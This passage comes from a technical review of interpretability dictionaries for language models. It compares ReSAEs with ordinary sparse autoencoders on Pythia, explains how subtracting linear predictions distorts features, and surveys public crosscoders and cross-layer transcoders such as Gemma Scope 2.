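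In Pythia, ordinary SAEs would probably do better if the comparison equalized the number of active latents used for each reconstruction. A ReSAE with 80 active latents at each of four layers uses up to 320 for its last reconstruction. At 80 per layer, it had not yet overtaken ordinary SAEs with 80, so it would presumably do worse than ordinary SAEs with 320.

Poduval and colleagues also took the damage from replacing all the layers together and subtracted the sum of the damages from replacing each layer alone. For example, if four replacements each add 0.5 to the loss alone but add 0.8 together, the difference is −1.2. In Pythia, this difference was large and negative for ordinary SAEs, but much closer to zero for the ReSAE with 80 or more active latents per layer. A ReSAE therefore makes it easier to predict the effect of editing several layers from the effects of single edits. A negative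 difference isn't harmful in itself, since it can mean that the replacements lose some of the same information, which the model can only lose once.

When the researchers deleted particular latents at every chosen layer to change the score of one concept and leave others alone, the ReSAE usually did better than ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs usually did better when the aim was to remove a misleading cue and keep the information needed for the task. With 160 active latents per layer in Pythia, deleting latents at all four layers gave an average score of −0.124 for the ReSAE and −0.013 for ordinary SAEs. Poduval and colleagues suggest that the ReSAE deletions also removed useful information.

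A ReSAE may also hide some of the computation that researchers want to find. If an MLP adds "is in France" as a linear function of "Paris", the map can predict the result, so no latent has to represent it. With a gap of eight layers, the map covers all the linear computation across them.

Subtracting a linear prediction can distort even a nonlinear feature. In the river-bank example, suppose that "this word is *bank*" and "this text is about rivers" are each present half the time, independently, with strength 1. The best linear prediction of "river bank" is then 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. Subtracting it leaves 0.25 when both or neither are present, and −0.25 when only one is. A latent trained on this remainder would not represent river banks. The problem is much smaller for rare features. If each input is present a tenth of the time, the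 remainder is 0.81 for a river bank and close to zero for everything else.

### What the public collections contain

Researchers who use ready-made dictionaries are limited to the designs other groups have trained, and most of these dictionaries cover one layer each. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models on December 19, 2025. For every layer of all five model sizes, it includes SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream, as well as transcoders with and without a linear path.

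McDougall and colleagues trained fewer dictionaries for several layers together than for single layers. They trained crosscoders on only four layers of each model, and CLTs only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They don't explain these limits, but the compute required is probably one reason. A full CLT for the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model has 351 decoders. One for the 62 layers of the largest model would have 1,953, and each decoder would also be larger.

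The four layers in each crosscoder are far apart. In the largest model they are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so the crosscoder would miss a feature that the model computes at layer 18 and erases by layer 29. These crosscoders are more useful for comparing distant stages of processing than for following a feature from one layer to the next.

McDougall and colleagues included the multi-layer dictionaries so that researchers could study circuits that cross layers, such as those behind jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Google DeepMind says that CLTs and transcoders with a linear path make multi-step computations easier to work out. A CLT's tendency to skip steps would also do the most harm when researchers study these computations.

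On one prompt for the 1-billion-parameter model, the CLT's attribution graph accounted for the same share of influence with fewer latents than the transcoders' graph. The team still recommends building attribution graphs with the per-layer transcoders, which are available for all five model sizes.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes some dictionaries trained from different random seeds, for one combination of size and sparsity. Researchers can use these to measure a baseline for matches between layers, which they could not do with the first Gemma Scope because it used one seed throughout.

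Groups outside Google have released CLTs too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents per layer, and one for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues published the weights of their CLT for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds circuits using public PLTs for the Qwen3 family, which have 163,840 latents per layer. According to *CLT-Forge*, published applications of CLTs were still limited in March 2026.
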